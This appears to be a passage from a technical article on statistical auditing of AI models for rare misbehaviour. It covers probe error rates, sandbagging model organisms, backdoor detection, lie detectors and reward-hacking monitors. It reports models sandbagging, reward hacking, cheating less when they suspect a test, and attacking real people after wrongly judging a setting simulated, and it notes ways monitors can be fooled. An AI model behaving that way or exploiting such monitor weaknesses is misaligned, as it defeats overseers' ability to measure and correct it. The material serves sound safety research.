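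Medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment have a similar limit. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a trial with five such groups per arm may be unable to detect a moderate effect reliably, no matter how many patients each group contains. Researchers can recruit more groups. An auditor can also add reference models to better estimate the average clean FPR and its spread, but the audited model is still a single model whose own FPR is unknown.

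Differences between models can be much larger than 0.2 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested language models that judged whether two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered exam questions correctly. TPR − FPR, where a "positive" is an answer judged correct, summarises how well a judge separates right from wrong answers. On biology questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

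Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded the true difference. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, which included the true difference but was too wide to show which model was more accurate. These judges read text, and they were unusually poor on this subject. A probe's error rates could be more or less stable across models, so an auditor has to measure them for the models concerned.

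An antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, early in the Covid-19 pandemic had the same weakness. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* puts the test's FPR at 0.5%, with an interval from 0.2% to 1.2%. Before weighting for demographics, the survey's estimate of the infected share was also 1.2%, the same as the top of that interval. One reanalysis gave a range from 0% to 2.1% for the infected share.

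An evaluator can bound the FPR without checking any transcripts. As long as the TPR is higher than the FPR, the flag rate can't be lower than the FPR, so the lowest flag rate in any group is an upper limit on the FPR, apart from sampling error. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applied this reasoning to mass testing in 79 Slovak counties. When the groups are models, the limit holds only for the one with the lowest flag rate, unless all the models share the same FPR.

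### Reading the flagged transcripts

An auditor can avoid most of this by having someone read the flagged transcripts. In the original audit of 10,000, that means about 110 readings. The chance that at least one true case is among them is

1 − (1 − π × TPR)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99905¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 99.99%

The FPR does not appear in this formula. If the audited model has an FPR of 1.2% instead of 1%, the auditor has to read 20 more transcripts, but the verdict stays the same. By reading 110 transcripts, the auditor will almost certainly establish that this model misbehaves, which flag counts alone could not reliably show even with unlimited transcripts.

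Reading the flagged transcripts also gives a better estimate of the misbehaviour rate. Nine confirmed cases would imply a rate of 9/9,500, or 0.095%, with a 95% interval from 0.04% to 0.18%. The flag count alone gives an interval from below zero to 0.32%.

But the calculation divides by the TPR, and reading flagged transcripts doesn't show what the probe missed. The auditor could also read unflagged transcripts, but with only about 0.5 missed cases expected among all 9,890, reading 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of finding one. The auditor therefore has to estimate the TPR from other evidence, such as the probe's performance on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and the TPR may be lower for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to include.

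Readers also make mistakes. If a reader wrongly confirms 1% of harmless flagged transcripts, 100 false flags yield one false confirmation on average, and the audit fails 63% of clean models. A verdict that rests on one case needs a second reader or evidence that others can check, such as a log of what the agent did.

The number of transcripts the auditor can read should determine the threshold. In the concentrated example, the maximum rule had a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 1% and 79% at 0.1%. An auditor prepared to read about 100 false flags could scan 10,000 transcripts at the first threshold and find 9.5 true cases, or scan 100,000 at the second and find 79. If transcripts are easy to obtain, scanning more of them at a stricter threshold finds many more true cases for the same number of false flags, provided the probe still has a reasonable TPR at very low FPRs.

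### Misbehaviour in 1 of 100,000 transcripts

The same audit usually finds nothing if the misbehaviour is a hundred times rarer.

| | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts expected in 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| True flags expected | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| False flags expected | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one true flag | 99.99% | 9% |
| Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of one | 3,150 | 315,000 |
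| Readings at that size | 35 | 3,150 |
| Transcripts needed to see the excess flag rate | 96,000 | 960 million |

With 10,000 transcripts, the auditor reads 100 false flags and has a 91% chance of finding no true case. If no case turns up, the auditor can still be 95% confident that the misbehaviour rate is below 3/(n × TPR), which here is about 1 in 3,200. With a TPR of 20%, the limit would be about 1 in 670. Neither limit rules out a rate of 1 in 100,000, at which a model would misbehave about 100 times in ten million transcripts.

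In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an automated audit of conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new type of misbehaviour. There is some evidence that the method would have detected one, because it found a behaviour known as calculator hacking when applied retrospectively to GPT-5.1. The paper calls this limited evidence of sensitivity, since it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

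Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. It missed a fourth, which was in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked, where the model also had internet access. In September 2026, the company described a far larger search, of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed all of those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

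The first stage scanned text instead of using a probe, but the design is the same. Reading the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would have taken people more than 750,000 hours, so a scan of this size is practical only with an automated reader, whose error rates then matter. Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check, because the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like.

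### Averaging over a window of queries

A service that can't read its flagged transcripts could try to reduce noise by averaging scores over many queries. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works for backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker trains into a model to appear only when an input contains a secret trigger.

The detector uses speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor activates, the main model starts producing the attacker's text, which the draft model is unlikely to propose, so the share of accepted tokens falls. This share, an average over tokens, is the query's score.

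Averaging helps most when every query in the window contains the trigger. On four backdoors in a 3-billion-parameter model, the AUC was between 0.929 and 0.974 for single queries, at least 0.991 for pairs, and 1.000 for windows of five.

Rare triggers are much harder to detect. When 5% of queries contained the trigger, the detector needed windows of about 100 queries for a strong AUC, and at 1% even windows of 200 were not enough. Wen and colleagues explain this by the expected number of triggered queries per window, W × p, where W is the number of queries in the window and p is the share that contain the trigger. If W × p is below 1, most windows contain no triggered query and look like clean traffic.

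However, having one triggered query per window does not guarantee detection. If a triggered query lowers the score by Δ and clean scores have a standard deviation of σ, the earlier formula for averaged scores gives a separation of pΔ√W ÷ σ, where p is the fraction of queries that are triggered and W is the window length. The window length needed for a given separation therefore grows with 1/p². If about 100 queries are needed when 5% are triggered, about 2,500 are needed at 1%, which fits the weak result at 200. At 1 in 1,000, about 250,000 would be needed.

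At that rate, changes in ordinary traffic would hide the signal. The average clean acceptance rate was about 0.68 for summaries and 0.83 for mathematics problems. If a trigger appears in 1 of 1,000 queries and lowers their acceptance rate by 0.5, the overall average falls by 0.0005. Replacing one summary in every 300 queries with a mathematics problem would raise the average by the same amount and hide the attack.

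Long windows dilute short attacks, just as they dilute short lies within a response. Because operators rarely know when an attacker will act, Wen and colleagues recommend running several window lengths in parallel, such as 1, 10 and 100, and raising an alarm if the score for any length crosses its threshold. The operator then has to calibrate the thresholds for all the lengths together.

### Conditions nobody has tested

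A misbehaviour rate is an average, so models that behave quite differently can have the same rate. Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 queries. The first misbehaves half of the time on one query and never on the others. The second misbehaves 1 time in 2,000 on every query. Both have an average rate of 0.05%, but anyone who finds the first model's bad query can usually trigger the misbehaviour within a few tries.

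In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) look at the worst queries rather than the average one. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. This probability can be one in a million for a query that has never produced the behaviour, so a test with no failures still gives information about risk. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 in n queries exceeds. Q(100) is then the 99th percentile, which approximates the highest elicitation probability among 100 queries.

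Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000, so that −log Q has fallen by a third. Another fall of a third gives about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries, and one more gives about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A model that looked safe on 1,000 queries could therefore fail noticeably often on the worst query of a larger deployment.

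Jones and colleagues fitted this relation to the ten highest values in tests of 100 to 1,000 queries asking for help with dangerous substances, then used it to forecast the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasting too low is more dangerous than forecasting too high, and these forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

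The method extrapolates from the test queries to a larger number of queries in deployment, assuming that both come from the same distribution. It therefore doesn't cover new kinds of query, such as those containing a trigger absent from the test. The method also needs probabilities of the behaviour. An auditor could compute the upper percentiles of a probe's scores instead, but would first need to calibrate the scores against how often the behaviour follows, since a harmless transcript may score high only because of its subject.

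### Labels for behaviour and labels for models

To test a detector of dispositions, researchers often train one model to misbehave and another not to, then check whether the detector can tell them apart. Each transcript can then be labeled by what happened in it or by how its model was trained. Yan and Hewitt (2026) recorded both labels in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

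Each pair of models was trained from the same base. On coding tasks, one model was rewarded for passing all the tests, and the other for passing some but not all. A response counted as a hack if it passed some tests and failed others. The detector was a language model, not a probe, that read the written reasoning and had to decide whether the model being tested was pursuing the stated task.

Yan and Hewitt scored the detector in two ways. The behaviour score rises when the detector flags hacks and falls when it flags anything else. The model score rises when the detector flags any response from the model with the faulty reward, including those without a hack. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and they can both equal 1 at once only if the faulty model always hacks.

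One faulty model, based on Nemotron 3 Nano, hacked in 66% of its coding responses after training that made models state their aims more openly. The detector's behaviour score was 0.15 and its model score was 0.97. To reach 0.97, it must have flagged roughly nine in ten of the responses without a hack.

Many of those flags were reasonable. A response that failed every test did not count as a hack, even if the model had tried to write faulty code and made it too faulty to pass any of them. The detector had correctly identified the aim, but the behaviour score counted the flag as an error. Conversely, a detector that flagged every hack and nothing else would have a behaviour score of 1 but a model score of at most 0.66.

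The conflict grows as misbehaviour becomes rarer. If transcripts inherit the label of their model, a perfect detector of behaviour has an AUC of at most (1 + π)/2, for the same reason as a perfect token probe on inherited labels. At a misbehaviour rate π of 1 in 1,000, the maximum is 0.5005. A detector that responds to a harmless side effect of training, such as a change in writing style, could reach 1.0 on the same transcripts without detecting any misbehaviour. Yan and Hewitt reduced this risk by training both models from the same base on the same tasks, so that only the reward differed. Comparisons between models with different bases or training data lack this control.

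## What audits of whole models have shown

An auditor of an unfamiliar model rarely has a second model, trained from the same base on the same tasks, to compare it with. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran an audit at AISI without such a comparison model. A red team built five models. Without knowing how the red team had trained them, a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities).

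### Five models and a blinded team

The red team made two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, by training each to underperform unless its input contained a trigger. Supplying the trigger raises the model's performance, which shows that it was holding back an ability it still had. Researchers call models built with a known fault "model organisms". The red team also trained harmless habits into three of the five models to cause false alarms.

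The blue team could compare each model with a reference model it knew to be harmless, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but not with the other four. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. For each model, it estimated the probability of sandbagging, which had to be at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a harmless model.

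| Model | What it was | Estimate, first phase | Estimate, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a weaker model on a wide range of tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only; overused double negatives and repeated multiple-choice options | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with the same habits as Oak | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
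| Yew | Harmless copy of the reference model, with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The team was right about one model in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). After the first phase, it recommended only Cedar for deployment. It was almost certain that Yew was a sandbagger, because it had expected Yew to be more capable than the reference model. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its estimates to meet the scoring rules.

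Most of the first-phase errors came from reading transcripts and trying prompts. The team also had probe scores that should have made it suspicious of Cedar, but did not trust them enough to rely on them.

### Matching scores to a reference model

The probes followed Apollo's design, and each model had its own. Raw scores from different models are hard to compare, because both the activations and the probe's weights differ. Taylor and colleagues therefore averaged the token scores over each response, then shifted all of a model's scores so that its median on ordinary control text matched the reference model's:

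adjusted score = score − audited model's control median + reference model's control median

Suppose the control medians are 0.8 for the audited model and 0.3 for the reference model. The auditor subtracts the difference, 0.5, from every score of the audited model, so a test response's average falls from 1.6 to 1.1. The auditor then compares the 1.1 with the reference model's scores on the same test.

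The shift removes a constant difference between two models but not a difference in spread. If one probe's scores vary twice as much as the other's, the same behaviour will look twice as large. The shift can also hide deception in a model that is deceptive everywhere. If deception adds 0.5 to every score, including scores on control text, the shift subtracts all of it. Taylor and colleagues warn that a hostile model could exploit this.

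Cedar's probe scores were clearly higher than the reference model's on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. After the game, the researchers also ran Cedar with its password and found that its scores were higher when it was sandbagging, even after they allowed for whether its answers were correct. This is the most convincing comparison in the study because the model, the probe and the tasks stay the same and only the sandbagging changes, but an auditor of a real model would not have the password.

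Oddly, at noughts and crosses, the probe tended to give higher scores to games that Cedar played correctly than to games it threw. The average score was still higher for the right model, but someone using the same scores to find the thrown games would have looked at the wrong games.

Oak's probe was uninformative because its scores were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when Oak had its trigger. The blue team checked for this kind of failure by prompting each model to sandbag and seeing whether the probe's scores rose as the test results fell. Oak's scores did not rise, so the team ignored them. This kept the team from being misled but left it without probe evidence about Oak. The red team had expected deception probes to work poorly on hacking exercises, since a model can fail an exercise without writing anything false.

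Many tokens scored high because Oak and Baobab used double negatives and repeated multiple-choice options. The blue team could see which words caused the high scores but found no clean way to correct for them. Control text helps little with a habit that appears mainly in tests, such as repeating multiple-choice options, because a model can do this only when a question has options.

The problem with Maple was the control text. The team had used a small set of harmless conversations that Maple had not written, and Maple's scores looked high by comparison, which added to the team's suspicion. The difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. Collecting more test transcripts would not have exposed the error, because an error in the control median shifts all of a model's adjusted scores by the same amount.

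After the game, the researchers also trained probes specifically to detect sandbagging, using text from the reference model when it was told either to do its best or to underperform. These probes scored Cedar higher than the reference model on hacking exercises and noughts and crosses, but not on a set of reasoning problems where Cedar was sandbagging as well. They also failed to flag Oak.

### Statistics with five models

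An AUC for models compares every bad model with every harmless one. With two bad and three harmless models, there are six pairs, so the AUC can take only seven values if there are no ties. There are ten ways to place the two bad models in a ranking of five.

| Pairs in the right order | AUC | Rankings that give it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 of 10 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2 of 10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2 of 10 |
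| 4 | 0.67 | 2 of 10 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 of 10 |

A detector that ranks models at random therefore has a one in ten chance of a perfect AUC, so no result on these five models could reach the usual 5% significance level, however many transcripts each model produced.

The blue team's own estimates can be used as scores. In the first phase, Cedar ranked below all three harmless models and Oak ranked above two of them, for an AUC of 0.33. In the second phase, Cedar ranked above all three and Oak tied with Maple, for an AUC of 0.58 with the tie counted as half. Neither AUC is distinguishable from guessing.

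The probes' success with Cedar has the same limit. A random ranking of the five models would put one of the two sandbaggers first 40% of the time. There is good evidence from many transcripts that Cedar's scores were high, but the evidence that high scores identify sandbaggers comes from only five models.

The TPR is just as uncertain. If a detector catches all n bad models in a test, the lowest TPR that is still plausible is the one at which n detections in a row would happen 5% of the time:

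95% lower bound on TPR = 0.05^(1/n)

| Bad models, all caught | Lower bound on TPR |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 13 | 79% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A detector that catches five bad models out of five could thus still miss almost half of all bad models. Likewise, a detector that flags none of three harmless models could still have an FPR as high as 63%. Showing that the FPR is below 5% would take at least 59 harmless models without a false alarm, the same minimum as for transcripts.

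These bounds also assume that the test models are independent random draws from the models the detector will be used on. Cedar and Oak both come from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the red team designed them to be hard to catch. Taylor and colleagues had five more models from an easier practice game, but they decline to estimate detection rates from ten models and one blue team.

### Lies that a model believes to be false

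In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), also at AISI, question whether such model organisms are lying. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and a model trained to imitate a weaker one may have learned only a habit. They reviewed seven families of openly available organisms, including the one Cedar and Oak belong to, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. A deception probe may therefore be correct to give Oak a low score and still be useless for finding sandbaggers.

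The researchers trained 13 organisms of their own by putting seven hidden behaviours into two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, leaving out one combination that did not lie consistently. One organism was trained to believe that the user is a woman but deny it when asked. Another deliberately makes mistakes in mathematics, but only in English. To check that an organism held its hidden belief when it answered, the researchers kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed it. They then tested some of the organisms on new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. In 78% of such cases, the organisms based on the newer Qwen model used the gender they had been trained to believe. The organisms trained to make mistakes in mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

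Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. The first was an Apollo-style probe, which averages over the response. The second was a probe trained to read the model's answer to the question "did you lie?". The third used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked 50 unrelated questions. The fourth was a language model that read the reasoning and the answer.

They first instructed 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to answer trivia questions honestly or dishonestly. They measured each detector's balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the share of honest responses left unflagged) on responses from a set of about 5,000. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71, each based on at most 31 models.

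The researchers asked each trained organism yes-or-no audit questions about its hidden behaviour and similar questions about behaviours it did not have. The gender organisms, for example, were asked 78 questions about the user's gender and 80 on other matters, such as the user's age. The table gives medians, first for prompted lies by the corresponding Qwen models and then for the trained organisms. The underlying rates were calculated over responses.

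| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted and trained | AUC, prompted and trained |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.85, 0.52 | 0.91, 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81, 0.65 | 0.87, 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85, 0.50 | 0.93, 0.62 |

The language model that read the reasoning did best on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected the organisms by the content of their reasoning.

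A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that the TPR is only four percentage points above the FPR. If a model switched from answering every question honestly to lying every time, the share of its answers flagged would rise by only those four points. The AUC of 0.75 shows that the scores contained information, but most of it was lost at the threshold, which the researchers had set for each probe to flag 1% of ordinary chat. If the scores of lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold would have given a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Finding that threshold requires labelled answers from models like the one under audit.

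The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave an untrained Qwen model the gender secret as an instruction, the averaging probe performed at chance, so it could not detect this kind of lie even in a model that had not been trained to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 there, which suggests that training the behaviour into the model caused that probe's decline.

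These figures measure how well detectors classify individual answers, not whole models. All 13 organisms had a hidden behaviour, and the harmless examples were other answers by the same organisms, so the study cannot give a false positive rate per model. An auditor could in principle combine many answers into a verdict on a model. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 35% and an FPR of 5%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.65. On average, it would flag 14 of 40 answers about the hidden behaviour and 2 of 40 answers about other things. If the answers are independent, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance.

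But the auditor would have to know which behaviour to ask about. A harmless model might also score high on questions about inventing citations, for example, just because of the subject, so the auditor would have to put the same questions to a reference model for comparison. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may still be useful as part of a larger audit.

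### A threshold set on the wrong unit

While reproducing Apollo's original probes, Cooney and colleagues found that the published code took the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary chat, and mistakenly used it as the threshold for response averages. When they set the threshold on response averages instead, the TPR on role-playing data fell from 96% to 73.2%. The 96% figure was therefore not measured at an FPR of 1% per response.

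The direction of the change is surprising because single token scores usually vary more than averages do, so a threshold based on tokens should be stricter and catch fewer lies. Response length might explain this. For example, a set of 100 harmless responses could include 98 with 200 tokens each and average scores of about 0, and two with five tokens each and average scores of 3. The two short responses supply only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, so they hardly affect the 99th percentile of token scores. But they are 2% of the responses, so a threshold on averages that flags only 1% of responses has to be around 3.

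### Asking the model directly

Answers to the audit questions also show why a model's report of its own sandbagging should be compared with a reference model's answers. Cooney and colleagues put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to Cedar, Oak and several ordinary models. Cedar and Oak both correctly answered that their training had taught them to underperform on certain tests. Unmodified Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer, but it was false for them.

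Oak also correctly confessed to sandbagging only on hacking exercises with tools. Cedar and both unmodified Llama models falsely made the same confession, so Oak's was not evidence of sandbagging, even though it was precise and correct. An auditor who saw only Oak's answers would have missed this.

Across all 11 questions, Llama-3.3-70B made three false confessions and Llama-3.1-8B, the reference model in the sandbagging audit, made six. Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI made none. Each percentage here is a share of questions answered by a single model. The difference between the Llama models and the others suggests that a false-confession rate measured on one model family cannot safely be applied to another.

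### Scores that follow the training data

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned six versions each of Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, all open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The versions differed in the share of fine-tuning examples that showed reward hacking, which was 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%. The other examples were ordinary instructions and answers.

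Their monitor turns the activations in the last four layers into a smaller set of features and gives each token a probability of reward hacking. It averages these probabilities over tokens and then over layers, and flags a response if the result is at least 0.5. The researchers trained it only on the 0% and 100% versions, not on the four mixtures.

The average score rose with the share of reward-hacking examples in all three families, although in Qwen it levelled off at the higher shares. If the scores were unrelated to the training mixture, four new versions would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24, so a rise in all three families is unlikely to be luck.

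The trend is still much weaker evidence than a correct verdict on an unknown model. All six versions in a family share a base model, and their training examples come from the same two sources. The monitor learned to tell the two extreme versions apart from tokens labelled by the version that produced them. A difference in writing style between the two sources would be enough to tell them apart and would produce the same rising line.

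An auditor of an unknown model has only one average score, with no scores from either end of the scale to compare it with. A score of 0.4 could come from a version trained on some reward-hacking data or from a harmless model with a different base. Wilhelm and colleagues did not set a threshold for whole models. A harder test would add harmless versions fine-tuned on unrelated data and check whether they also score near zero.

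A rising average does not guarantee good verdicts on individual responses either. The researchers compared the monitor's flags with GPT-4o's judgments of the same responses using F1, which combines the TPR with the share of flags that are correct. For the mixtures, F1 ranged from 0.760 to 0.946, with no steady trend. In the Qwen family, the version trained only on reward hacking had the lowest F1 of the six versions, 0.784. F1 can differ from the rising line because it is calculated from verdicts on individual responses, while each point on the line is an average for one kind of model.

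### Tests that the model recognises

All of these audits use transcripts from tests, but auditors want to know how the model will behave in deployment. Its behavior there can differ if it detects when it is being tested.

A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test creates a sampling problem for auditors. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 transcripts, misses nothing and finds no misbehaviour. The 95% upper limit on the misbehaviour rate is then 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. But if the model suspected a test in 90% of the transcripts, only the other 1,000 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. The upper limit for that behaviour is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. Even those 1,000 may be a poor sample of real use, because something about them made a test seem unlikely.

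That calculation is a worst case, because a model can suspect it is being tested and behave no differently. Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 counted only the transcripts in which evidence from the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The share was 43%, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

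*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured such a change in a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, on a task where the model often cheats. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. On this task, an auditor whose test was that obvious would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. The experiment was small, taking a couple of days and covering a single task, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

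A probe's measured error rates can also be misleading if the model knows it is being tested. Cooney and colleagues point out that a capable model might recognise an evaluation of lie detectors and tell easily detected lies during it, saving subtler lies for later. The measured true positive rate would then be higher than the rate in real use. Cooney and colleagues know of no study that has tested this for lie detection.

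Misbehaviour that does appear in a test is harder to dismiss. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the same evaluation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. An auditor who follows this advice would give a failed test nearly its full weight and discount a clean one according to how often the model suspected a test.
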